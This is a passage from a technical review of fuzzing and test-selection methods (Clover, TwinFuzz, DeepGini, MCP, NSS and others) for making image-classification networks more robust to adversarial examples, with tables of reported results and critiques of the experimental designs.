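Preferring low CC reduced the gain in all 16 comparisons, by 21.21 points on average. On CIFAR-10, with a suite of 1,000, the gain fell from 54.45 points to 17.18. However, the changed rule reversed only the order in which Clover fills the last places from a layer, not the order of each seed's own test cases. With suites smaller than the first layer, it would still have taken the highest-CC test case from each seed it selected, but it would have selected the seeds where that value was lowest. The result therefore partly reflects the choice of seeds and doesn't directly compare high-CC and low-CC versions of the same image.

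The borrowed changes contributed less. Wang and colleagues removed them by starting every attempt from the seed's gradient alone, but this also removed the seed's own best change, so the drop of 4.52 points is the joint effect of removing both. If the code follows the printed algorithm, nothing then varies between attempts, and the fuzzer makes the same test case every time it returns to a seed. In that case, a single six-step gradient attack on each seed, followed by selection by CC, was enough for 92% of Clover's gain.

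The version with the Gini score gives the clearest evidence that CC matters mainly for selection. Its pools and Clover's both had a mean CC of about 0.94 and came from about 16,000 seeds, so the fuzzer found much the same kind of failures with either score. But the suites selected from these pools had a mean CC of 0.36 with the Gini score and 0.99 with CC. Most of the 23.74-point difference in robustness gain must therefore come from which test cases the rule chose.

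The version of Clover with FOL used RobOT's KM-ST rule to choose its suites and still beat RobOT by about 10 points. Since both used the same score and selection rule, the advantage must come from Clover's way of altering images and its wider range of seeds.

The shifted copies may not be necessary. Using 5 copies instead of 20 changed the gain by at most 2%, and so did reducing δ to 0.001. A shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so CC is then almost the same as the network's confidence in the wrong label on the test case itself. The δ experiment is hard to interpret because δ also sets the number of gradient steps, but ranking test cases by plain confidence might work as well as CC. The paper doesn't test this, and the Gini version ranks in the opposite direction, putting the least certain test cases first.

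The perturbation limit ε had a much larger effect than any setting of CC. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.01 cut the gain roughly in half. But Clover's advantage over its competitors doesn't seem to come from larger changes, because its test cases were on average no further from their seeds in L2 distance than those of RobOT or ADAPT.

### Variety on ordinary and hardened networks

Wang and colleagues measured a suite's variety by counting its seeds and its distinct combinations of seed and wrong label. On the ordinary networks, Clover's suites averaged 3,250 seeds and 3,250 combinations. RobOT's averaged 1,931 seeds and 2,101 combinations, and ADAPT's averaged 941 seeds and 1,603 combinations.

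The average suite size was also 3,250, so every test case in Clover's suites came from a different seed. Layered selection guarantees this whenever the pool covers enough seeds. The other two fuzzers used KM-ST, which ignores where a test case came from. The complete pools give a fairer comparison of the fuzzers themselves:

| Fuzzer | Seeds, ordinary networks | Combinations, ordinary networks | Seeds, hardened networks | Combinations, hardened networks |
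|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1,314 | 5,664 | 826 | 1,614 |
| RobOT | 5,773 | 8,118 | 293 | 357 |
| Clover | 16,049 | 23,265 | 4,785 | 5,068 |

The hardened networks were two ResNet-20 networks for CIFAR-10 and two ResNet-56 networks for CIFAR-100. In each pair, one network had been adversarially trained with half of the images in each batch replaced by attacked versions, and the other with all of them replaced. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 test images as seeds because the training images had already been attacked many times during training. They also halved ε to 0.025.

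Clover's lead in variety grew on these networks. Its suites averaged 2,946 seeds and 2,993 combinations, compared with 652 and 883 for ADAPT and 267 and 309 for RobOT. On another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Clover found more than 5,000 failures in five hours, while RobOT and ADAPT found none, even when Wang and colleagues ran them for 24 hours and doubled ε.

But the test cases Clover generated from each seed varied little. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, it generated 173,842 test cases from 5,550 seeds, an average of 31 per seed, yet nearly every seed led to only one wrong label. Test cases with a high CC were also scarce. The mean CC of Clover's suites fell from 0.80 for 1,000 test cases to 0.54 for 6,000, whereas it stayed at 0.99 on the ordinary networks.

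Wang and colleagues did not retrain the hardened networks, because that would have trained them on altered copies of the test images. The results therefore show that Clover can still find varied failures after adversarial training, but not that retraining on those failures would make the networks more robust.

The same group has tried changing the seeds instead of the fuzzer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced Aster, which makes replacement seeds for networks trained on augmented data. With these seeds, loss-based fuzzers produced 166% more test cases and failed on 31% fewer seeds, while coverage-based fuzzers produced 110% more test cases and failed on 22% fewer seeds. The 2025 doctoral thesis *A Contextual Robustness-Oriented Testing Framework for Deep Learning Models* adds Basil, which alters each seed using changes from the seed itself and from another seed, until the set of seeds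 stops becoming more varied. Basil's seeds improved the effect on robustness by 18% to 46% over the baseline methods.

### How TwinFuzz compares two networks

In *TWINFUZZ*, Dai, Mo and colleagues retrain networks that have already had some adversarial training. They distinguish training-specific robustness (resistance to the attack used in training) from generalised robustness (resistance to different or stronger attacks). Their fuzzer is meant to improve both.

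TwinFuzz uses two networks for the same task. The "resistant" network is the one under test, and has had adversarial training with FGSM and PGD on 20% of its training data. The "vulnerable" network makes more mistakes and serves only for comparison. The process has five steps:

1. An existing attack alters a set of images.
2. Both networks label each altered image. TwinFuzz keeps the image if the labels agree and discards it if they differ.
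3. TwinFuzz discards any image that the attack has changed too visibly.
4. It uses the remaining images as seeds and alters each one repeatedly along the gradient of an objective, with a random step size. When a seed has used up its allowance of alterations, TwinFuzz moves on to the next.
5. When the fuzzing ends, it retrains the resistant network on the images it has collected.

TwinFuzz's seeds are therefore already attacked images, whereas Clover starts from unaltered ones.

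Dai and colleagues call step 2 agreement mining. An attack usually fools the vulnerable network, so if the resistant network gives the same label, it has probably been fooled too. From this agreement, they infer that the image lies near a decision boundary, where the resistant network is unstable. Because the comparison doesn't need correct labels, it would be useful for large sets of unlabelled images.

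TwinFuzz keeps an attacked image if the vulnerable and resistant networks give it the same label, and discards it if they disagree. If the image shows a cat, TwinFuzz keeps it when both networks label it a dog, but also when both correctly label it a cat, because it can't distinguish a shared mistake from a failed attack. Agreement also doesn't show how close the image is to a decision boundary. Both networks could be 99% sure that the cat is a dog, in which case the image might be far from any boundary.

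The filter in step 3 uses the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and multiplies the three results. It is meant to follow human perception more closely than pixel distance does. Brightening a whole picture slightly can change every pixel but leaves its structure intact, so it lowers SSIM less than random speckles with the same L2 distance. For other kinds of data, Dai and colleagues suggest a different quality measure, such as BLEU for text.

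### TwinFuzz's objective

The objective in step 4 combines FOL with a new score, the Lagrangian information bottleneck, or LIB:

LIB = β · I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z)

X is the input, Z is the network's internal representation of it, and Y is the correct label. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. According to the theory behind the score, a network generalises poorly if its representation keeps too much detail about the input. TwinFuzz therefore searches for images that raise LIB to try to expose this weakness.

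Mutual information is hard to compute for a large network, so Dai and colleagues replace the formula with one that the fuzzer can calculate:

β · H(Ŷ) + L

H(Ŷ) is the entropy of the network's prediction, which is high when the network is unsure, and L is the cross-entropy loss. They describe this as a lower bound on LIB. The first half of the argument supports that, because the prediction depends only on the representation and so can't contain more information about the input than the representation does. But the loss is an upper estimate of the other term, apart from a constant, so the total need not be a lower bound. It makes more sense as a rule of thumb that favors inputs with high uncertainty and high loss.

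These two rewards can conflict. Suppose the correct label is cat, and the network gives these probabilities to two altered images:

| Cat, dog, frog | Loss | Entropy | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.11 | 4.72 | 5.16 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 3.25 | 7.05 |

Increasing β shifts TwinFuzz's selection from images the network misclassifies with high confidence toward images on which its prediction is uncertain. The loss also requires the correct label, so only TwinFuzz's comparison of the two networks works without labels.

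For FOL, Dai and colleagues use RobOT's published L2 formula, which leaves out how far the image has already moved. This part of the objective therefore favours images where the loss is steep.

### TwinFuzz's results

Dai and colleagues tested TwinFuzz on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, ImageNet and PACS, a collection of photographs, cartoons, sketches and art paintings. They used nine network designs, ranging from LeNet-4 to ViT-Base, a large vision transformer. They compared TwinFuzz with RobOT, ADAPT, DeepXplore and DLFuzz. Every fuzzer started from the same attacked images, and retraining used a set of test cases 10% the size of the training set.

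The experiments used three attacks. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary. BIM repeats small FGSM steps, and MIM adds momentum so that each step partly follows the previous ones. In the test of training-specific robustness, the same attack supplied both the starting images and the images for scoring. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent over 11 combinations of network and data set, excluding PACS.

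| Fuzzer | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 28.6 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
| DeepXplore | 24.5 | 24.3 | 23.8 |
| DLFuzz | 25.8 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| ADAPT | 34.8 | 41.5 | 39.9 |
| RobOT | 46.9 | 54.8 | 53.5 |
| TwinFuzz | 65.8 | 66.3 | 67.0 |

TwinFuzz had the highest average under every attack. Retraining with DeepXplore or DLFuzz made the networks less robust. In the RobOT experiments, the same tools had made ordinary networks much more robust, so their test cases may help a network with no defences but undo some of the benefit of earlier adversarial training.

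To test generalised robustness, Dai and colleagues used one attack for the starting images and another for scoring, and compared TwinFuzz with RobOT:

| Attack for starting images | Attack for scoring | RobOT | TwinFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | DeepFool | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| DeepFool | BIM | 47.7 | 60.7 |
| DeepFool | MIM | 47.0 | 59.8 |

TwinFuzz's advantage was 17.4 points in the first row, 13.0 in the second and 12.8 in the third. On BIM and MIM, retraining with RobOT's test cases gave almost the same accuracy as adversarial training alone, so they seem to have added little protection against a change of attack. TwinFuzz's test cases added more than 12 points of accuracy on these two attacks.

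However, BIM and MIM were not entirely new to these networks, because both closely resemble PGD, which had already supplied part of the adversarial training. DeepFool is more different, but its images lie just across the decision boundary of the network it attacked, so even a small shift in that boundary can make the network classify them correctly. A new DeepFool run could look for the new boundary. The high accuracies on DeepFool images are therefore weak evidence of how far an attacker would now have to alter an image.

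The gains were much smaller when the type of picture changed as well. On PACS, Dai and colleagues trained the networks on photographs, cartoons and sketches, then tested them on adversarial versions of art paintings. TwinFuzz improved robust accuracy over adversarial training alone by 0.4 to 3.7 points, depending on the network and attack.

Clean accuracy fell for all 13 combinations of network and data set, by 0.05 to 1.61 points. These losses include the accuracy lost in the initial adversarial training. Only two losses exceeded 1 point, one for a CIFAR-10 network and one for an ImageNet network.

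Dai and colleagues also removed one part of TwinFuzz at a time. The table gives the resulting drop in average robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Part removed | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement mining | 18.9 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| SSIM filter | 19.2 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| LIB | 16.6 | 14.9 | 15.3 |

TwinFuzz's lead over RobOT was 18.9 points on DeepFool, 11.5 on BIM and 13.5 on MIM, so removing any one part eliminated most or all of it. If the parts helped independently, the other two should have preserved some of the lead. Perhaps they work only in combination, for example because LIB is useful only with well-chosen seeds. The experiment doesn't include versions with two parts removed, which would help test this.

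### Confident failures and boundary cases

Clover favours images that the network mislabels with high confidence and still mislabels after small random shifts. TwinFuzz is supposed to favour images near a boundary, where a small shift could change the label, and such images would usually have a low CC. In Clover's experiments, preferring low CC removed 38% of the robustness gain, so the two selection rules seem to conflict.

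Clover and TwinFuzz could both be right, because they retrained different kinds of network. An ordinary network makes confident mistakes around most of its training images, and retraining on a few thousand examples can correct many of them. Adversarial training removes some of these mistakes, which would explain why Clover found so few high-CC failures in hardened networks. The remaining failures may lie closer to the decision boundaries, where TwinFuzz looks for them.

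TwinFuzz's images may also be further from the boundary than Dai and colleagues suggest, since agreement doesn't measure distance and the loss term rewards confident mistakes. They could check this by computing the CC of TwinFuzz's test cases. To find out which kind of image helps more, someone would have to retrain the same hardened networks on suites from TwinFuzz and from Clover, which Dai and colleagues didn't include in their comparison.

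## Choosing a suite from a pool: uncertainty, diversity and random choice

A selection rule can work on any finished pool, whichever fuzzer or attack produced it. The rules in RobOT and Clover are designed for pools that contain only failures. Most other rules were first developed to reduce labelling work by picking inputs that the network probably gets wrong, so that people can label those first. Researchers have also used some of these rules to choose among known failures. In the largest controlled comparison on that task, DeepGini, one of the best-known rules, did worse than picking at random.

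### Uncertainty

Suppose a company has 100,000 unlabelled photographs and can afford to label 1,000. If its network is 95% accurate, it will misclassify about 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, and the other 950 labels will only confirm correct predictions. The company would rather start with the photographs the network has probably misclassified.

DeepGini, which dates from 2020, ranks inputs by how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes:

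Gini score = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to class i. For an output of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the score is 0.62. For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), they add up to 0.9606, so the score is about 0.04. The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's probabilities would differ. DeepGini selects the inputs with the highest scores.

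An even simpler rule, MaxP, selects the inputs whose highest class probability is lowest. It usually agrees with the Gini rule, but it ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) equally, whereas their Gini scores are 0.50 and 0.62.

Both rules make sense for unlabelled inputs. If the network's probabilities were accurate, it would misclassify about half of the inputs with a top probability of 0.5 and about 2% of those with a top probability of 0.98. Real networks are often overconfident, but the ranking still works as long as less confident predictions are more often wrong.

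*Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared eight such rules and random choice on ten image networks. Each rule selected 10% of the ordinary test images. Its score was the number of failures it found divided by the largest number it could have found within that budget. MaxP averaged 0.70 and DeepGini 0.69, compared with 0.14 for random choice. PRIMA and TestRank, more elaborate rules that train a separate model to predict failures, averaged 0.55 and 0.25. Hu and colleagues note that an earlier study also found that simple rules worked better.

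Uncertain inputs can be good training data too. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 10,000 images, then repeatedly added 5,000 more from a reserve and retrained from scratch. Accuracy rose up to twice as fast when they added the most uncertain images first as when they added random ones. The advantage was in speed, since the whole reserve was eventually added under every selection rule. The images were unaltered, and the main measure was clean accuracy.

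### Class boundaries

DeepGini scores each input separately, so it can fill a suite with inputs that the network confuses in the same way. If a network is often unsure whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, such pictures may take up most of the suite and crowd out pictures of trucks that look like ships.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple-Boundary Clustering and Prioritization to Promote Neural Network Retraining*, introduced a rule called MCP to prevent this. MCP groups inputs by the network's two most likely labels, so all pictures with dog as the first choice and cat as the second form one group. It then takes inputs evenly from the groups. Within each group, it starts with the inputs that have the lowest ratio of the highest probability to the second highest. A picture with probabilities of 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for cat has a ratio of 1.67, so it comes before one with 0.98 and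 0.01, whose ratio is 98.

Shen and colleagues tested MCP with three networks and 33 simulated testing contexts. Retraining on MCP's choices improved the networks significantly more than retraining on the choices of existing rules. But Hu and colleagues could choose only 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 9,900 possible pairs of labels, so MCP could not take an image for every pair. On one of their two CIFAR-100 networks, MCP scored 0.15 for finding failures, compared with 0.14 for random choice and 0.63 for DeepGini.

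According to *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026), newer rules such as DATIS, RTS and DeepGD outperform both MCP and CertPri. CertPri ranks each unlabelled input by an upper bound on how much retraining on it could reduce the loss.

### Unusual activations

Surprise adequacy looks inside the network instead of at its output. It compares the neuron activations that an input produces with those of the training data. The distance-based version, DSA, is a ratio:

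DSA(x) = distance to the nearest training input of the predicted class / corresponding distance to a training input of another class

Suppose the network labels a photograph as a dog. If the first distance is 2 and the second is 8, DSA is 0.25, and the photograph fits well among the dogs in the training data. If the distances are 6 and 3 instead, DSA is 2, and the label is more doubtful. A second version, LSA, estimates how common similar activations are in the training data and gives rare ones a high score.

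The original proposal for surprise adequacy was to choose a suite with a wide range of scores, from familiar inputs to very strange ones. In later comparisons, including that of Ma and colleagues, the rule takes the inputs with the highest scores, so the results don't measure how well the original proposal works.

### Neuron sensitivity

Huang, Bu and colleagues, in *Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection*, measure how much the activations change when the input changes slightly. Their rule, NSS, first makes a harmless alteration to 10% of the candidate inputs, such as a small rotation or blur, and finds the 10% of neurons that react most. It then alters every candidate and adds up the changes in those neurons:

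score(x) = Σ |Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x′)|

Here Nᵢ is the output of neuron i, and x′ is the altered version of x. In the paper's example, the outputs of three sensitive neurons fall from 0.4 to 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.4, which gives a score of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. For another input, none of the three outputs changes, so its score is 0 and NSS ranks it last. Restricting the sum to sensitive neurons cut the time for one small network from 383 seconds to 42.

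Huang and colleagues tested NSS on eight combinations of network and data set. The candidates were images they had shifted, rotated, blurred or altered in other ordinary ways. They deliberately used undertrained networks so that there would be enough mistakes to find. The table gives averages over all eight combinations. The last two columns show the increase in accuracy after retraining on 5% or 20% of the candidates.

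| Rule | Failures among the 5% selected (%) | Gain with 5% (points) | Gain with 20% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 4.37 | 4.80 |
| DeepGini | 56.2 | 4.78 | 5.75 |
| NSS | 74.2 | 6.16 | 6.54 |

NSS did best on average, and its 5% suites improved the networks more than DeepGini's 20% suites. The set-up may explain part of its success, because NSS measures sensitivity with the same seven kinds of alteration that produced the candidates.

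DeepGini's 5% suites contained more than twice as many failures as the random ones but raised accuracy by only 0.41 points more, so finding mistakes and improving the network are evidently different goals, even when the inputs are unlabelled.

Huang and colleagues excluded adversarial attacks, which they consider unrepresentative of real data, and did not test NSS on a pool of known failures. In such a pool, NSS and Clover might often choose different inputs, because NSS favours inputs whose activations change easily, whereas Clover favours failures that keep the same wrong label after small random shifts.

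### What changes when every input is a failure

A fuzzer's pool needs no search for mistakes, because the fuzzer saves only failures. The question is which of these mistakes to train on.

Suppose the two outputs from the DeepGini example are both for altered pictures of a cat, and each output gives the probabilities of dog, cat and frog in that order. Without the correct label, the first picture seemed much more likely to be misclassified. The label shows that the network misclassified both, so the Gini score can no longer help to find a mistake. It still ranks the first picture higher, but only because the network assigned a lower probability to its wrong answer.

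| Probabilities (dog, cat, frog) | Gini score | Loss with cat as the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.61 |

The ranking could even be the wrong way round. With cross-entropy loss, training raises the correct label's score in proportion to one minus that label's probability, which is 0.70 for the first picture and 0.99 for the second. A stronger correction isn't always better, since a confident mistake could be an odd case that teaches the network little about other images. But DeepGini's reasoning gives no grounds for preferring the less confident mistake. The Clover paper by Wang and colleagues likewise points out that DeepGini assumes a higher score means a higher chance of misclassification, and that this assumption can't distinguish between test cases the network has already misclassified.

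### Confident mistakes

Even for finding mistakes, selecting by uncertainty can fail if the network makes them confidently. Hu and colleagues used a genetic search to alter images until the network assigned a wrong label a probability above 95%, or above 50% for CIFAR-100. They mixed these images into the ordinary test set and used each rule to select 10%, as before. DeepGini and MaxP found none of the confident mistakes on any of the ten networks. On average, random choice and DSA each found 9%, MCP found 5% and TestRank found 14%.

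Hu and colleagues also added images to the test set that the network labeled correctly but with little confidence. DeepGini's score for finding failures fell from 0.69 to 0.14, about the same as random choice. When they then retrained networks with these images in the pool, 55 of 80 lost accuracy. When the pool instead included images the network had confidently mislabeled, 70 of 80 still improved, though nearly always by less than with ordinary test images alone.

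Adversarial attacks differ in how confident a model is in the mistakes they cause, which can explain why the results of Ma and colleagues seem to contradict those of Hu and colleagues. Ma and colleagues found that uncertainty predicted mistakes better after they added adversarial images to the test set. The rank correlation between low confidence and misclassification rose from between 0.10 and 0.36 on real images to between 0.64 and 0.78 on most mixtures. The attacks they describe alter an image until the predicted label changes and then stop, which usually leaves the image close to a decision boundary, where confidence is low. PGD, as the fuzzing experiments use it, keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and DeepGini would rank the most confident of the resulting mistakes last.

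Ma and colleagues also suspected that the scores were partly separating adversarial images from real ones, rather than images the network got wrong from those it got right. When they tested only adversarial images, including intermediate versions that the network still labelled correctly, the scores were somewhat less accurate.

### Five rules on the same pools

The Clover paper contains the most direct test of choosing among known failures. Wang and colleagues compared five rules: random choice, DeepGini, RobOT's KM-ST and BE-ST, and Clover's layered selection by contextual confidence (CC). They used Clover here only for selection, and every rule chose from the same three pools for each network. FGSM and PGD supplied one pool of 100,000 test cases, ADAPT supplied another, and RobOT supplied the third.

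For each of three pools and four networks, Wang and colleagues used each rule to select suites of seven sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 test cases. This gave 84 suites per rule, and the full comparison required 420 retrained networks. They scored the networks on FGSM and PGD images, as in their fuzzing experiments.

CC selection beat random choice in all 84 cases. KM-ST beat it in 39, BE-ST in 12 and DeepGini in none. DeepGini was the worst of the five rules in 49 cases. For the two best rules, the table gives the average difference from random choice in robustness gain, in percentage points.

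| Network and data set | CC selection | KM-ST |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Fashion-MNIST | +5.51 | +0.47 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | +6.30 | −0.93 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | +7.40 | −1.18 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | +3.21 | +0.27 |

The advantage of CC selection ranged from 0.56 to 18.30 points. In one case on CIFAR-10, with a suite of 10,000 from the FGSM and PGD pool, CC selection gave a gain of 62.49 points and random choice gave 51.66.

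Wang and colleagues compared each rule with random choice using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and rank of the differences between paired results. The p-value for CC selection was at most 0.00001 in every pool, while those for the other rules were between 0.33 and 1.00. DeepGini had a p-value of 1.00 even though it did worse than random choice every time, so they must have tested only whether each rule was better than random.

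These p-values also overstate how much independent evidence there is. The 84 cases come from only four networks, and suites of different sizes from the same pool probably shared many test cases. Wang and colleagues repeated their fuzzing experiments three times but don't mention repeating this one.

The experimenters both invented CC and ran the comparison, so their choice of networks, pools and training settings could unintentionally favour their own rule. This is less of a concern for the results on DeepGini, KM-ST and BE-ST, since the experimenters had no obvious reason to favour random choice over those rules. Because the attack set was fixed, the comparison also doesn't show how the networks would do against a fresh attack.

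### Low and high confidence in the same pool

A second experiment suggests why DeepGini did so badly. Wang and colleagues divided the FGSM and PGD pool into five sections by CC, from 0–0.2 to 0.8–1, and retrained the networks with suites of equal size from each section. The gain increased with each higher section on all four networks. On average, suites from the highest section gave gains 11.02 points larger than those from the lowest on Fashion-MNIST, 14.30 on SVHN, 25.46 on CIFAR-10 and 9.74 on CIFAR-100.

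On CIFAR-10, a suite from the highest section beat the next larger suite from the lowest section by an average of 18.72 points, even though the larger suite had up to twice as many test cases.

A test case with a high CC usually has a low Gini score, because the network assigns the wrong label with high confidence. DeepGini therefore tends to select from the sections where retraining helped least. A random suite contains test cases from the whole range of confidence, so its results should fall between those of DeepGini and CC selection, as they did in the 84 cases. KM-ST also draws from a wide range, but of first-order loss, so it isn't surprising that its results were close to those of random selection.

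High CC may not be the direct reason that retraining helps. PGD images probably have a higher CC than FGSM images on average, because PGD takes more steps and raises the loss further. The section with the highest CC could then contain mostly PGD images, and retraining on them might help because they come from a stronger attack. Dividing only the PGD images by CC would rule out the choice of attack as the explanation for any difference between sections.

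### Why random choice does well

A random suite has about the same make-up as its pool. If 8% of the failures are trucks that the network labels as ships, about 8% of the suite will be too. A rule that ranks test cases by one score can leave out whole groups that score low and fill the suite with near-duplicates that score high.

The variety in a randomly chosen suite depends on the pool. If two attacks had each altered the same 50,000 images once, a random suite of 1,000 test cases would contain versions of about 995 different images. ADAPT's test cases come from far fewer seeds, 1,538 in the fuzzing experiments on CIFAR-10. Even if every seed had produced the same number of test cases, a random suite of 1,000 would cover only about 740 seeds, whereas Clover's layered selection would cover 1,000.

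Wider coverage of the seeds is unlikely to be the main reason for CC selection's success. If it were, the advantage over random choice should be largest on ADAPT's pool, but it averaged 4.93 points there, 4.73 on RobOT's pool and 7.17 on the FGSM and PGD pool, where a random suite already covers many seeds. Picking seeds at random and then taking one random test case from each would be a useful extra baseline, because it would show how much layering achieves without CC.

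Random choice also takes almost no time. In one set of timings, it took a fraction of a second to pick 200 inputs from every pool for a data set, whereas selection by k-multisection coverage took an average of more than an hour. A new rule has to improve retraining enough to justify any extra time it takes, and testing whether it does requires a comparison with random choice.

### Fifteen rules on images, text and Android apps

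Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. It covers 15 rules, including random choice, on handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps and pictures for predicting a car's steering angle. They tested 30 combinations of network and data, with suites of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. Five of the rules don't work for steering angles, which leaves 1,640 scenarios.

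The pools in this study contain unlabelled inputs, many of which the network already gets right. In the settings with altered data, half of each pool is original and half altered. After retraining, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the rest of the pool, so the gain covers both original and altered inputs. The study therefore tests rules on the task they were mostly designed for, and its gains are not comparable to Clover's.

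A suite that covers more kinds of mistake should help more, because retraining on one kind improves accuracy much less on the others. Zhang and colleagues grouped failures by their features and retrained networks on 85% of one group. On film reviews, accuracy rose by an average of 79 percentage points on the rest of that group and 16 points on the other groups. On digits, the figures were 67 and 21 points.

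The rules that measure variety directly did fairly well. In classification, k-multisection coverage gave the highest average gain, 4.37 points. Geometric diversity, which scores a whole suite by how varied its features are, gave 4.31. PACE, which divides the pool into clusters and takes representative inputs from each, gave 4.15. MCP and DAT, both designed specifically for retraining, gave smaller gains of 2.85 and 4.01. DAT takes uncertain inputs from the familiar data and random ones from the unfamiliar data. For steering angles, PACE was best, with a gain of 5.25 points.

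None of these leads is strong evidence against random choice. Even k-multisection coverage did worse than random in at least 10 of the 22 classification settings. DeepGini, which gained 3.59 points on average, did worse than random in at least 15, even though its suites contained an average of 59 failures, compared with about 16 in the random suites. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random selection can outperform specialised rules for retraining.

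DSA was by far the best rule for finding mistakes but the worst for retraining. It found an average of 105 mistakes in suites that averaged 125 inputs, but retraining changed accuracy by an average of −0.28 points. The worst losses came from the Android settings, where Zhang and colleagues retrained only on the selected apps, without the original training data. Training on only a hundred or so of its own mistakes can easily make a network lose much of what it had learned. But DSA also did worse than random choice in at least 13 of the 15 settings where they kept the original data.

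### The adversarial settings

Retraining had its largest effects in some of the adversarial settings. For digits and Android apps, Zhang and colleagues made the altered half of the pool with FGSM, PGD and BIM. For film reviews, they replaced or swapped words. The table gives the accuracy gains in percentage points, averaged over the four suite sizes. Entropy is an uncertainty score that usually ranks inputs in much the same order as DeepGini.

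| Rule | Digits | Android apps | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.34 | 5.45 | 7.49 |
| Entropy | 35.99 | 5.80 | 8.30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 37.42 | 6.51 | 8.72 |
| LSA | 36.61 | 6.05 | 8.14 |
| DSA | 37.01 | −9.21 | 5.98 |
| DAT | 34.48 | 6.21 | 9.07 |

Random choice did best of these six rules on digits, but all the others except DSA beat it on apps and reviews. DeepGini also beat random choice on both, with gains of 5.81 and 8.23 points. Uncertainty can therefore still help find failures in a pool that mixes adversarial and ordinary inputs.

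The number of failures in a suite made surprisingly little difference to the gain on digits. Every input that DSA selected was a failure, compared with about half of the random suite and 12% of the inputs that k-multisection coverage selected. Yet the three gains were within 1.4 points of one another. Perhaps a few dozen altered digits of almost any kind are enough to train a small network against these attacks. Part of the gain could also come from the additional training. The results don't include a network retrained for equally long without any selected inputs, which would help to separate these explanations.

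The paper's figures for the other two pools are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues list the Android network's accuracy on its adversarial pool as 57.28%, so a random suite of 125 tests should contain about 53 failures, but theirs averaged 11. For film reviews, the listed accuracy is 42.89%, so they should have found about 71 failures, but they found 39. These pools may have been easier than the listed accuracies suggest, so it is hard to tell how well the results would apply to stronger attacks.

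The suites were also much smaller than Clover's, and the ranking of the rules for retraining depended on suite size. STD, a rule that selects inputs with widely spread features, had the lowest average gain with suites of 50 and the highest with suites of 200. The uncertainty and coverage rules ranked lower as suites grew. Zhang and colleagues tried suites of 500 to 1,000 in only one setting, ordinary film reviews. In that setting, geometric diversity raised accuracy by an average of 4.90 points, random choice by 4.50 and DeepGini by 3.42, while k-multisection coverage, which ranked first overall with small suites, lowered it by 0.18.

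## How the fuzzing budget limits the result

A selection rule can choose only from the test cases the fuzzer has found. Four limits affect which cases the fuzzer finds and how many are used for retraining: the total run time, the number of attempts on each seed before the fuzzer moves on, the perturbation limit ε, and the suite size.

Total time and attempts per seed determine how many seeds a run reaches. A fuzzer that makes two attempts per second makes 7,200 in an hour. That is enough for 50 attempts on each of 144 seeds, or 5 attempts on each of 1,440.

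### Seeds reached in five minutes

Short runs reach very few seeds. For the Clover experiments, Wang and colleagues worked out how far ADAPT and RobOT get in five minutes:

| Data set | ADAPT: seeds | ADAPT: test cases | RobOT: seeds | RobOT: test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 350 | 205 | 756 |
| SVHN | 30 | 3,417 | 183 | 1,767 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 1,023 | 120 | 763 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 404 | 60 | 310 |

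ADAPT had 10 seconds for each seed, or 20 on CIFAR-100, and this limit determined how many seeds it used. On SVHN, it produced almost twice as many test cases as RobOT from a sixth as many seeds.

The test case counts are almost exactly one-sixtieth of what each fuzzer produced in five hours, so they are probably average rates from long runs rather than measurements of separate five-minute runs. At these rates, ADAPT would need 50 hours to visit 18,000 seeds once, or 100 hours on CIFAR-100. RobOT would need 7 to 25 hours.

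ADAPT could therefore visit at most 900 CIFAR-100 seeds in five hours, and 675 of them led to at least one test case. On Fashion-MNIST, 1,435 of at most 1,800 seeds did. Most of the seeds it visited yielded failures, so the time it spent on each seed kept its pool narrow.

Wang and colleagues chose longer budgets because, in a preliminary experiment, test suites from five-minute runs made no meaningful difference to robust accuracy. In the RobOT experiments, however, even five minutes of fuzzing gave sizeable gains. The number of seeds may partly explain the difference. A network could easily learn less from 404 test cases made from 15 photographs than from the same number made from 400.

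### More time, more test cases or a better fuzzer

In the Clover experiments, Wang and colleagues ran each fuzzer for half an hour, one, two and five hours, then retrained on suites of four sizes. They did this for all four networks, with three repeats. Clover chose its suites by contextual confidence (CC), and the other two fuzzers used KM-ST. The table gives the mean robustness gain over the four networks, in percentage points.

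| Fuzzer and time | 1,000 test cases | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
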